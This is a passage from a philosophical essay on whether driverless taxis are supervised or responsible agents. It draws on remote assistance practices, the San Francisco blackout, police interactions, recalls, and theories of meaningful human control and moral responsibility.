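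The vehicle normally starts the exchange. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks send a request in certain situations, such as an unusual road closure, and that staff can respond only with information or advice. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, its driving system sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently continue without help. A worker certified for that type of request answers it, for example by checking whether the cabin is clean or suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The driving system stays in control in the meantime, and Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before the answer arrives.

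The worker then moves on to a request from another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish and Waymo's staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. About 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is one worker for every 43 cars, or for about 340 miles of driving every hour, which is more than anyone could watch.

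Remote staff therefore attend to a car mainly when it requests help, whereas a referee watches for fouls that players don't report. A car won't normally request help with a problem it hasn't recognised. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them, and staff who wait for requests are unlikely to catch that kind of error.

At most companies, remote staff can only advise the car. At Motional, the car stops and proposes a plan, which a worker approves or replaces. In unusual situations, such as an emergency scene, the worker may also direct the car to move or to stop safely. Tesla gives its staff the most control. They can move a robotaxi a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the driving system grants them access, and the system then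 limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained workers prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get off a fast road. The company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

None of these powers is fast enough to prevent a collision. Waymo reports a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its staff in the Philippines. At 40 mph, a car travels 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the worker then takes five seconds to look at the scene and answer, the car travels another 89 metres. Waymo acknowledges that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which it leaves to the driving system.

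*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists transmission delay among its main findings. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Fractions of a second matter when someone is steering a car from a distance, but not when the car keeps driving itself while it waits for advice. In that case, the seconds the worker spends thinking matter more than the transmission delay.

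More importantly, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders know that staff can influence the cars but not how often they do. Senator Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It would also support Nyholm's claim, because frequent corrections would be better evidence that staff supervise the cars. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not material, because the cars resolve most of them alone. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would avoid this problem, but Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

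### Whether a car that can decline advice still defers

According to the senator's report, every company promised that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice. This is reassuring if the remote worker makes a mistake or sees outdated video. But Nyholm's supervised agent is supposed to defer to its supervisor, and if the car always makes the final decision, the worker seems more like an adviser than a supervisor.

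Whether the car defers depends on what it declines and why. Waymo gives an example in which a remote worker suggested a path and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to ride across. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the worker proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. A warehouse employee whose manager tells her to move a pallet will also wait for a colleague to walk past. She still defers to the manager, because the manager decides where the pallet goes and she decides only when it is safe to move it. If the car instead dropped any advice that scored worse than its own plan, the worker's suggestion would be just another option for the planner, and the car would not be deferring to anyone.

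It also matters whether the instruction is to go or to stop. A car that refuses to go stays where it is, so the worker loses some time but the car does nothing against the worker's wishes. A worker could not supervise a car that could refuse to stop. The refusals companies describe mostly concern suggested paths, and apart from Motional's, the letters contain little about orders to stop. Someone judging a car should find out whether staff can order it to stop without waiting for a request, how long it takes to comply, and whether it ever refuses.

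In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus without help, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The incident is good evidence that the car defers to people, and it shows that a car can also defer too much. As the senator's office argues, it casts doubt on the companies' assurance about dangerous advice.

The incident suggests a general limit to the safeguard. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, so it can reject one that would hit a cyclist. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer about what it is looking at, because it asked when its own perception was uncertain. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information. A quarter-second delay is an unlikely explanation, because a bus normally keeps its lights on and its stop arms out for much longer.

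### The San Francisco blackout

A shared pool of staff may also be too small when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing.

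Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledged that a spike in requests had created a backlog, and that delayed answers had sometimes added to the congestion. Fortune describes videos of cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking. Some stood in the middle of an intersection while other drivers swerved around them.

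A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$, and $s$ workers each answer at a rate $\mu$, then once requests outnumber answers, the number waiting after time $t$ and the wait facing the next car are

$$Q = (\lambda - s\mu)\,t \qquad \text{and} \qquad W = \frac{Q}{s\mu}$$

Suppose 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day the cars send 30 a minute, and there is hardly any queue. During a blackout they send 50. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published the real ones.

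| Minutes since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| 20 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 7 minutes 30 seconds |

The staff fall behind by only 10 answers a minute, but after half an hour a car waits over seven minutes for an answer that normally takes seconds. If requests then return to 30 a minute, clearing the queue takes another half hour. A real queue's growth would slow over time, because a waiting car may not send another request and some cars would resolve the problem without help.

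The company could stop this queue from growing by adding five workers or by cutting requests by a fifth. Waymo announced changes to cut requests. It gave its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said the confirmation checks were a precaution from its early deployment, which it was now adjusting to its current scale. These changes are sensible for traffic, but they mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark signals.

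The blackout also qualifies what the companies later told the Senate about unanswered requests. Interiano wrote that if staff do not respond, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A vehicle that can do this does not depend on staff to avoid a crash, but a car that waits in an intersection can still block a fire engine, even if it is unlikely to hit anything.

Waymo could do more than advise its cars. As the outage went on and officials urged residents to stay off the streets, the company paused its service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It could withdraw all its cars even though its staff could not keep up with individual requests. This is better evidence of supervised agency than the advice is, because people gave the order and it overrode what the cars would otherwise have been doing.

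### Officers who override the rules

Because the traffic signals were out, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Of the possible supervisors, an officer is the most like a referee, since she sees the car directly and can give an order at once. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to interact with its cars. But an officer's order has no effect unless the driving system recognises both the gesture and the authority of the person making it.

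Testing whether a car obeys an officer is different from testing whether it follows traffic rules, because officers often order what a rule forbids. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, a car that follows only the light will stay stopped, while a car that defers to the officer will go.

| Traffic light | Officer's signal | Car that follows only the light | Car that defers to the officer |
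|---|---|---|---|
| green | go | goes | goes |
| red | stop | stops | stops |
| red | go | stops | goes |
| green | stop | goes | stops |

As with two ranked rules, the difference shows only when the officer's signal conflicts with the light. A car that never broke a rule would fail the test the first time an officer waved it through a red light.

If a car obeys a police officer's orders whatever they are, part of its conduct is under someone else's control, which is what Nyholm means by deference. This is true even if engineers achieve it by writing a rule. Traffic law tells drivers to obey the police, and an engineer using a rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues describe could rank "obey the officer" above "stop at red". But this rule doesn't determine what the car should do until an officer gives an order. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the reason that such an order provides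 "content-independent", meaning that it is a reason to act because of who gave the order, whatever the order is.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because a car might stop for an officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped, according to the regulator's notice as reported by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026). Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

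The cars deferred to officers, but not reliably for as long as the order lasted. If an officer tells a person to wait and a bus then passes between them, the person keeps waiting, because the order stands until someone withdraws it. To do the same, the software must store the order as well as track the officer's position while the officer is hidden, as a good tracker does with a cyclist. If it loses the order while the light is green, it has no other signal to wait.

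On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol gave a less explicit kind of order on Interstate 280 in San Francisco by holding back traffic while workers cleared debris from the road. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a "traffic break", patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo car approached the front of the traffic, edged toward a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo then stayed behind them.

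The officers stopped the car, and Nyholm's definition mentions an authority who "can stop us", but a fallen tree could have stopped it too. Until the officers blocked its path, the car did not defer to them. It treated the patrol cars at least partly as obstacles to get around, whereas a deferential driver would have stayed behind them even with an open lane alongside. The highway patrol was not in contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the officers had no quick way to reach anyone who could instruct the car.

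On the same day, Waymo finished updating its cars for manual traffic control, in which officers and other emergency staff direct traffic at intersections. But a traffic break works mainly through the movements of the patrol cars, so a car could pass every test with hand signals and still not understand that a police car is swerving to order traffic to stay back.

A car can also defer to too many people. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a highway that it is not allowed to use. A car that obeyed anyone in a reflective vest would be easy to hijack. So a car counts as supervised only if it defers to the right people and refuses everyone else, and its engineers should test both.

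### Whether software updates count as supervision

Engineers have by far the greatest power over a car, since they can change anything about how it drives. Nyholm counts them among its supervisors, but they mostly learn how it drove afterwards, from logs, recordings and complaints, and their repairs take weeks. The recall over hand signals covered cars running software from before 17 September 2026, and Waymo completed the update 50 days later. In the school bus case, the corrected software reached the last cars eight weeks after the first event that Waymo knows of.

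A company can act faster by restricting where its cars go, as Waymo did on the day one of its cars drove into floodwater. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports that Waymo also kept its cars off highways after the construction-zone incidents in April and May.

There is a reasonable case for Nyholm's view. Many human supervisors work after the fact. An editor reads a reporter's article once it is written, and a surgeon's department reviews completed operations. Nyholm doesn't specify in his definition how soon the authority must be able to act. If engineers regularly look for mistakes and correct them, they are overseeing the car's behavior over many trips.

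However, an update cannot stop a car that is about to do something wrong, and a collision cannot be undone. An editor, by contrast, can hold back an article before anyone reads it. It is also unclear whether a car defers to an update. Deferring means giving way to someone whose wishes conflict with what one would otherwise do, as the Waymo fleet did when the company ordered it to park. An update removes the conflict by replacing the old software, so it is more like retraining an employee than overruling her.

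Both sides have a point, because they are considering different things. Engineers supervise a car's recurring behaviour if they actually monitor it, but they don't supervise a particular trip. If the possibility of a later update counted as supervision, a car that its maker checked once a year would be supervised at every moment in between. A car was therefore supervised on a certain evening only if someone could have acted that evening. For most driverless taxis, the only people who could are the remote staff, the operations staff who direct the fleet, and any police officer at the scene.

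### Regulators

Regulators are even further removed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that a crash report prompted the agency to investigate the Santa Monica crash, and that it opened the investigation on 28 January, five days after the car hit the girl. Much of NHTSA's information comes from the company it is investigating. In its questions about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for every allegation the company knew of that a car had passed a bus during loading or unloading, or as the stop arm was starting to extend. This lets the agency learn of many incidents that no police officer witnessed, but only if the company has recorded them and answers fully.

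Unlike a hand signal, a regulator's order goes to the company rather than directly to the car. California's freeway ban took effect five days after the Interstate 280 incident, and Waymo had to carry it out by changing where its cars were allowed to drive. The regulator therefore supervises the driving system only indirectly.

The federal government has no standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced legislation on where remote staff may work, how much transmission delay is acceptable, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. The reporting requirements would help most in determining whether anyone supervises these cars, especially if companies had to report how often their remote staff's advice changes a car's plan.

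### Control without anyone steering

Each of these candidates supervises a driverless taxi only some of the time or in some respects. Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems, because people can control a machine without watching it or being ready to take over. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a philosophical definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They adapted the definition from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, according to which people control what they do if it results from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

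The definition has two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. The second, "tracing", requires that one can trace the behaviour to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

The tracking condition can be tested in the same way as goals and rules, by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. People want traffic to slow down near a school because children may run into the road. A car tracks that reason if it slows when children are likely to be nearby and drives normally when the school is closed. If it drives at the same speed in both cases, it doesn't track the reason, even if a person inside has a brake pedal.

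Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the theory to cars in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020). They order human reasons by how close the reasons are to the act. A driver's intention to turn left at the next corner is "proximal", while her plan to get home safely and society's interest in quiet residential streets are more "distal". A car can respond to distal reasons without receiving any proximal commands. On this view, people who never touch the car may have a good deal of meaningful control over it, and having a hand on the wheel does not guarantee much.

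The theory fits several of the cases quite well. In Tempe, Vasquez could have braked at any moment, but Uber's software did not respond to the most important reason, that a woman was crossing the road. On Interstate 280, the officers wanted to protect the people clearing debris, and the Waymo car did not respond to that reason until patrol cars blocked its way. The theory also explains why a car can be under control between requests for help, when no remote worker is paying attention to it.

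It is less clear whose reasons the car should track. During the blackout, a passenger wanted to get home, Waymo wanted its cars to be cautious, and the city wanted the intersections clear for emergency vehicles. A car that waited for confirmation in the middle of an intersection tracked the company's reasons rather than the city's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can reply that the theory is meant to reveal such conflicts so that designers and public authorities can settle them. That is a fair reply, but it means that nobody can say whether a car is under meaningful human control until someone has decided which reasons count.

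A more basic objection is that the theory may not distinguish control from good design. Suppose a company builds a fleet that responds perfectly to every reason its designers thought of, and then closes its offices, so nobody can reach the cars. The next week, the city decides to clear a street for an evacuation the designers had not foreseen. The cars keep using the street, and no one can make them stop. It would be odd to describe this fleet as under human control, even during the first week, when it drove well.

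A defender could answer that the cars fail the tracking condition because they cannot respond to the city's new reason. But then whether the cars were under control in the first week depends on reasons nobody had yet, which engineers cannot test for in advance. The practical substitute is a way for people to give a car orders its designers did not anticipate, such as Waymo's order to its fleet to pull over and park during the blackout.

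## Testing whether the car can answer for what it does

When Waymo ordered its fleet to pull over during the San Francisco blackout, the cars only had to follow the order. Responding to criticism takes more than that. Someone who tells a taxi driver that she shouldn't have driven past a school bus expects her to understand the criticism, and then either admit the mistake or explain why it wasn't one. Nyholm denies that an automated car can do this, but he defends his claim in a single sentence. Testing it on a real car requires specifying exactly what the car would have to do.

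### What a responsible driver can do

Nyholm defines responsible agency as a combination of several abilities. Suppose parents complain to a driver who passed a stopped school bus with its stop arm out.

- Grasping the criticism: she understands what the parents object to and why, so she can apply it to cases they didn't mention. If the point is that children may step out unseen, it also applies to an ice cream van.
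- Defending the act: she can offer a principle that the parents could accept too, for example that she moved to let an ambulance through.
- Changing course: she waits next time, and does so because the parents are right, however angry or powerful they are.
- Standing firm: if the parents are wrong, perhaps because they saw a different car, she can say so and go on driving as before.

Defending an act is different from explaining it. In its school bus recall, Waymo explained what caused the cars' behaviour but didn't claim that the cars had been right to drive on. Engineers can find such causes in a log file, and a thermostat's behaviour has causes too.

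Nyholm refers to Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) to show how this differs from obedience. In one of Darwall's examples, someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry about your pain, which would also give any bystander a reason to help. Or you might demand that he move because it is your foot. The demand makes sense only if he can recognise your right to make it and hold himself to it, and he could make the same demand of you. People in this relation owe each other reasons. By contrast, an officer waving traffic through a red light doesn't owe the drivers a justification on the spot, and they don't need one to comply.

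One can therefore test for responsible agency by varying two things separately: who objects, and whether the objection is sound.

| Who objects | Is the objection sound? | Agent that only defers | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervisor | yes | changes | changes |
| supervisor | no | changes | argues back |
| bystander | yes | carries on | changes |
| bystander | no | carries on | explains why it carries on |

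The two agents behave alike only when a supervisor's objection is sound. So if all of its maker's corrections were good ones, a car's long record of accepting them is no evidence that it is responsible.

A person can argue with an order and still obey it, as when an employee tells her manager that an instruction is mistaken and then carries it out. When the remote worker in Austin gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus, a human driver who could see the flashing lights would have told the worker to look again. The car deferred to the worker and drove on without objecting, though it may have been sensible to design it that way.

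### Car, child and adult

Nyholm compares an automated car with a small child and an adult. His comparison, with the names of the rows shortened, is as follows.

| | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | yes | yes | yes |
| Principled agency | yes | yes | yes |
| Supervised agency | yes | yes | yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible agency | no | no | yes |
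| Can act independently | no | yes | yes |
| Can act in collaboration | yes | yes | yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | no | no | yes |

A small child crosses the room to reach a toy she can see, follows her parents' rules and stops when they step in, so she has the same entries as the car in the table for basic, principled and supervised agency. The table doesn't show that the child pursues goals in a kitchen, a park or a stranger's house, whereas the car does so only in traffic. For a real car, the entries for principled and supervised agency depend on the rules and moments in question.

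The car and the child differ only in whether they can act independently, by which Nyholm means on their own initiative. A child who starts playing with her toys because she wants to is acting independently, even if her father is watching. If he tells her to rake the leaves and checks how she does it, she is working toward his goal, and Nyholm counts the raking as something they do together. Nyholm thinks all of a car's driving is like the raking, because a person picks the destination, and designers and lawmakers set the safety goals and traffic rules.

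Independence in this sense does not determine who is responsible. The child has it when she plays, yet she is not a responsible agent. An employee who drives only where her employer sends her lacks it at work, but she is fully answerable for running a red light. So choosing its own destinations would not make a car any more answerable for its driving.

Nyholm expects the child to become a responsible agent soon. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes toddlers as agents who lack moral concepts, such as the concept of wrongness. A three-year-old who has hurt her brother may stop only because her father looks stern. Over the next few years, she learns that some rules hold only because an adult made them, while others hold regardless. For example, talking during story time is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. She soon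 uses such distinctions to object when her parents do something she thinks isn't fair, which is an early form of standing firm.

Children learn much of this by facing criticism before they can fully understand it. Philip Pettit has observed that parents treat children as if they were already fit to bear responsibility in order to make them fit to bear it. Criticizing a car does not change it. Its next software update may improve its driving but will not necessarily bring it closer to understanding an objection. The fact that a child will be responsible later does not make her any more to blame now, but unlike the car, she is already going through the process that will make her responsible.

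### Judging a choice and acting on the judgment

Pettit sets out the requirements differently. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he gives three conditions for an agent to be fit to bear responsibility: it faces a choice that matters morally, it has the understanding and evidence needed to judge the options, and it has enough control to choose based on that judgment.

An automated car behind a stopped school bus faces a choice that matters morally, because a child may be crossing. It also has a good deal of control, because its planner picks the highest-scoring path and the car follows it. If the score were a moral judgment, the car would be acting on that judgment. Whether the car meets Pettit's conditions therefore depends on whether scoring a path amounts to judging that taking it would be right or wrong.

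A functionalist cannot dismiss the score just because it is a number, but can point to functions of moral judgment that the score lacks. Semler suggests that anyone with moral concepts can at least tell moral norms from conventional ones. To test the car for this ability, an engineer could delete the stop arm rule from its software, as if the state had repealed it. A driver who understood why the rule existed would still wait if children were nearby, but the car would drive past unless another rule, such as the one against collisions, made it wait. People can also ask whether their own priorities are mistaken, whereas engineers had to find the wrong ranking behind Waymo's school bus violations.

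Pettit also distinguishes an excuse from an exemption. An agent whose ability to judge or control its act fails in part, like a driver dazzled by the sun, has an excuse. If the ability is missing altogether, the agent is exempt from blame. A car is exempt, so the SUV that hid the girl from the Waymo car in Santa Monica isn't an excuse for the car, though it may be part of one for the company.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted, requires the process behind an act to respond to reasons. This involves recognising reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and reacting to them. The car reacts fairly well, since it brakes for a child in the road. But it does not recognise the child's safety as a reason, which would involve being able to compare it with other reasons and see why it outweighs them.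 People did that when they set the car's priorities. A car can therefore be under meaningful human control on the adapted theory without being responsible on the original one, because the adapted theory only requires its driving to track reasons that people recognise.

The process must also be the agent's own, and Fischer and Ravizza think this depends on the agent's past. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* contrasts their view with "structuralism", on which only the agent's psychology at the time of the act matters. On their view, people make the process their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for other people's reactions to it, but no driving system has come to see itself this way.

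The fact that engineers gave a car its priorities does not by itself rule out responsibility. One might object that the car could never own those priorities, just as a person might not own values that someone had secretly implanted in their mind. List replies that parents also shape their children's characters, but we don't usually hold them responsible for what their adult children do. However, grown children can examine what their parents taught them and reject some of it. Driving software that could do the same with its priorities would have a much better claim to own them, even if engineers wrote the first version.

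### Whether the car lacks a function or consciousness

So far the car has failed because of things it cannot do, but some philosophers think it would fail even if it could do them all. Duncan Purves and colleagues argue that a machine whose decisions always matched a good person's would still not make them for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would not want to send such a soldier to war, even if his conduct was flawless. A car may brake for a child exactly as a caring driver would, but without caring about the child. Purves and colleagues regard this as a reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but they think benefits such as fewer mistakes could outweigh it, so their argument doesn't imply that automated cars should stay off the road.

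Semler counts them among those who think that moral judgment requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the one judging. Semler rejects this requirement and asks us to imagine philosophers and engineers building a robot with every ability of a moral agent but no phenomenal consciousness. He goes through four abilities (acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and moral understanding) and concludes that each is possible without experience. Acting, for example, requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but a person may believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Semler does assume that a moral agent needs "access consciousness", meaning that its memory and reasoning can use the contents of its mental states, but this is a matter of function, and a machine could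 have it without feeling anything.

We don't have to settle this dispute to agree about the cars now on the road, because they lack the necessary abilities anyway. If someone gave a car consciousness and left its software otherwise unchanged, a crash might hurt it, but it still could not understand a complaint about its driving. Its position would be like that of an injured animal. If engineers instead gave the car all the missing abilities but no consciousness, Semler's argument would support treating it as a responsible agent, while Purves and colleagues would object.

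Sparrow's argument about punishment relies on consciousness more directly. He argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit target for blame and punishment. Since punishment has to make its target suffer and a machine cannot suffer, he concludes that nobody can hold a machine responsible. Engineers do "punish" a network in a technical sense when they train it by trial and error. If the simulated car hits something, the training program subtracts points, and the network adjusts to hit things less often. But nothing in this process suffers, so Sparrow would count it as correction rather than punishment.

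In *När maskiner fattar beslut*, a Swedish article on responsibility for decisions made by machines, Hedlund (2020) imagines a car that speeds up because dirt on a stop sign makes the sign look like a speed limit of 90. She writes that this car would hardly suffer from a punishment, let alone understand that it was one. An animal can suffer without that understanding, as when a dog is hit and does not know that the blow is a penalty for something it did. So even if engineers built a car that could feel pain, hurting it would not amount to holding it responsible unless it could also connect the pain with something it had done wrong.

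The capacity to suffer is also a poor guide to who is responsible. A small child can suffer but is not yet a responsible agent. A company cannot suffer, except through the people in it, but courts often punish companies, as with the punitive damages against Tesla in the Benavides case. Sparrow could reply that such awards punish a company only in name. He would then have to either explain why it makes sense to blame companies or deny that it does.

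### The comparison with companies

List and Pettit hold that companies can be responsible in their own right, in addition to their managers and staff. A company can reach judgments that none of its members share, which *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* describes as strong evidence that the company is a separate agent. Suppose three directors have agreed to let their cars back onto the freeway only if the software has passed tests on lane closures, police signals and emergency vehicles. Each director thinks the software has failed a different one of the three tests. They vote on each test separately, and the software passes each by two votes to one. The company therefore puts its cars back on the freeway, although every director believes the software isn't ready.

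If one of these cars then hits a road worker, it seems wrong to put the whole blame on any one director, each of whom voted honestly. List would hold the company itself responsible for its procedures. He argues that a well-organised company can meet conditions much like Pettit's, because it may have an ethics committee that judges what is permissible and managers who act on those judgments. Outsiders can also challenge it and get reasons in reply, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". If a company can be responsible without a consciousness of its own, a machine might be too. List concludes that nothing about electronic hardware rules this out in principle.

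Waymo showed conversability in two of the earlier cases, but its driving system took no part in either exchange. After the Santa Monica crash, the company defended the car's driving by comparing it with what an attentive human driver would have done. One may reject that defence, but the company gave reasons that others can dispute. In the school bus case, it conceded that the software's priorities were wrong and changed them.

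A natural objection is that a company can answer its critics only because the people in it can. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. A machine would need some other mechanism. This answer is consistent and leaves machine responsibility possible, but it does not provide the mechanism. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* is more skeptical, arguing that robots do not seem to qualify as moral agents even if we grant them the relevant control and knowledge. In 2021, List did not claim that any truly conversable machine existed. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, but that does not settle whether a car that uses one can answer for its driving.

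List also argues that automated cars need moral agency. A car may have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into a parked vehicle's mirror. Nobody can specify every such situation in advance, he writes, so the car must be able to reason about what is right. This conclusion is too strong. A rulebook like that of Censi and colleagues, which ranks harm to people above damage to property, would make the car hit the mirror in many situations that nobody had specified. But a car that follows the rulebook cannot detect when the ranking is wrong for the case at hand.

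He describes two ways to build moral agency into a machine. Engineers could program moral constraints or train the software on thousands of traffic situations labelled with the right response. Constraints are hard to write but easier to verify in advance than trained software, which may come closer to human judgment. Either method might produce a car that chooses well without being able to discuss its choices. A car trained on labelled examples could pick the right response every time and still be unable to follow an argument that one of the labels was wrong.

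List thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or someone else takes it on. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Nyholm doubts that anyone should want such AI in a car, and thinks agency under human supervision may be the only kind worth building into machines that drive people around. If people could persuade a car not to make a mistake, they could perhaps also persuade it to make one, which is a good reason to be cautious about building such a car. But people can supervise a car that argues with them, provided it still stops when they tell it to.

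### Blaming machines as a practice

One can also question whether an agent must pass any test before people may hold it responsible. Gogoshin (2021) notes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that philosophers treat it as almost settled that robots cannot be responsible, because they lack features such as consciousness and empathy and because holding them to account seems senseless. P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) instead explains responsibility through people's reactions to one another, such as resentment and gratitude. Some of Strawson's followers conclude that the practice of holding others responsible comes first, and that being responsible means having a place in that practice.

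Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses this idea to argue that some of the ways we hold people responsible can extend to machines. For instance, people can impose sanctions on a system, and the system can adjust its behaviour. He admits that this differs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to each other, and in a later article clarifying the argument, he accepts that AI is not close enough to us in kind. His position is therefore more modest than the phrase "artificial moral responsibility" suggests, and is compatible with Nyholm's verdict on the car.

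Letting the practice of blame come first is still a problem because people sometimes blame the wrong party. We correct such a mistake by finding out what the accused did and was able to do, not by learning whether blaming people like her was customary. If it became customary to blame cars, we would still have to ask whether a car can do what blame demands. People can restrict where a car may drive or change how it behaves, as they might when they blame each other. But other parts of blame, such as demanding a justification or an apology, require someone who can understand the demand.

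Even the parts that carry over work differently for cars. After the school bus incidents, Waymo updated all its cars, most of which had probably never driven past a stopped bus. Punishing thousands of drivers because a few had broken the law would be unjust, but updating thousands of cars is sensible, because the purpose is to prevent future violations and no car deserves anything for its past. Tigard acknowledges a related worry, that accounts that justify punishment by its consequences may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from everyone else.

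Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders avoid the problem by separating moral agency from responsibility. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without an outside prompt and can adapt. The agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. A machine without a mind can meet these conditions, and can then be the source of a harm without being responsible for it. The right response to a harmful machine is to modify it, disconnect it or delete it.

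An automated car probably qualifies as a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense, although one whose network stays fixed between updates adapts only in a limited way. This doesn't contradict Nyholm, since Floridi and Sanders also deny that such a machine is responsible. They disagree with other philosophers mainly about what "moral agent" means, and Semler calls their account highly revisionary. The advantage of their usage is that it draws attention to harms that machines cause even when nobody is at fault. But it applies equally to a guide dog, and most people who hear that a car is a moral agent will assume that they can blame it, so anyone who uses the term for a car should add that the car can't be blamed.

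### Retraining after a crash

One might argue that when Google changed its software after the 2016 bus crash, the car itself was responding to criticism, though slowly and indirectly.

However, a change that follows criticism is not always an answer to it. Suppose a cyclist complains that a driver nearly hit him, and an eye surgeon then corrects the driver's vision. She will drive more safely, but her better eyesight is not her reply to the cyclist, because to reply she would have to understand his complaint. In the car's case, Google's engineers understood the complaint and altered the software, much as the surgeon altered the driver's eyes.

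One way to test who is responding to criticism is to compare justified and unjustified complaints. Suppose parents complain to a company that its cars don't wait for school buses, while commuters complain that the cars wait too long. The engineers could update the driving system to make the cars wait or to make them drive past, and either update would work equally well. Whether a complaint is justified therefore affects the driving only through the engineers' judgment, so the engineers are the ones responding to criticism, on behalf of the company.

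A car that learned directly from complaints would be a harder case. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should want a similar ability in military robots. Robots that have to tell friend from foe will sometimes make mistakes, so it would be useful if they could interpret and respond to people's expressions of blame.

Suppose a car lets people rate its speed on each street. Its software lowers its usual speed there by 0.1 mph for every "too fast" and raises it by 0.1 mph for every "too slow". On a street beside a school, 10 parents choose "too fast" and 30 commuters choose "too slow", so the car drives 2 mph faster than before. It makes this change without an engineer, but it responds to the number of complaints and not to their merit. If engineers gave the parents' ratings five times the weight, the car would instead drive 2 mph slower than before, but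 the engineers would have decided for it whose complaints were sound.

To respond to a complaint's merit, the car would have to connect the parents' complaint with the danger it describes, that children may step out from between parked cars. It would then have to check whether this danger exists on the street, slow down if it does, and otherwise keep its speed however many people complain. Engineers may one day build such a car. A test of a car that learns from complaints should include complaints it ought to reject, because a car that slows down after every justified complaint might also slow down after every unjustified one.

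## Judging a car that explains its own driving

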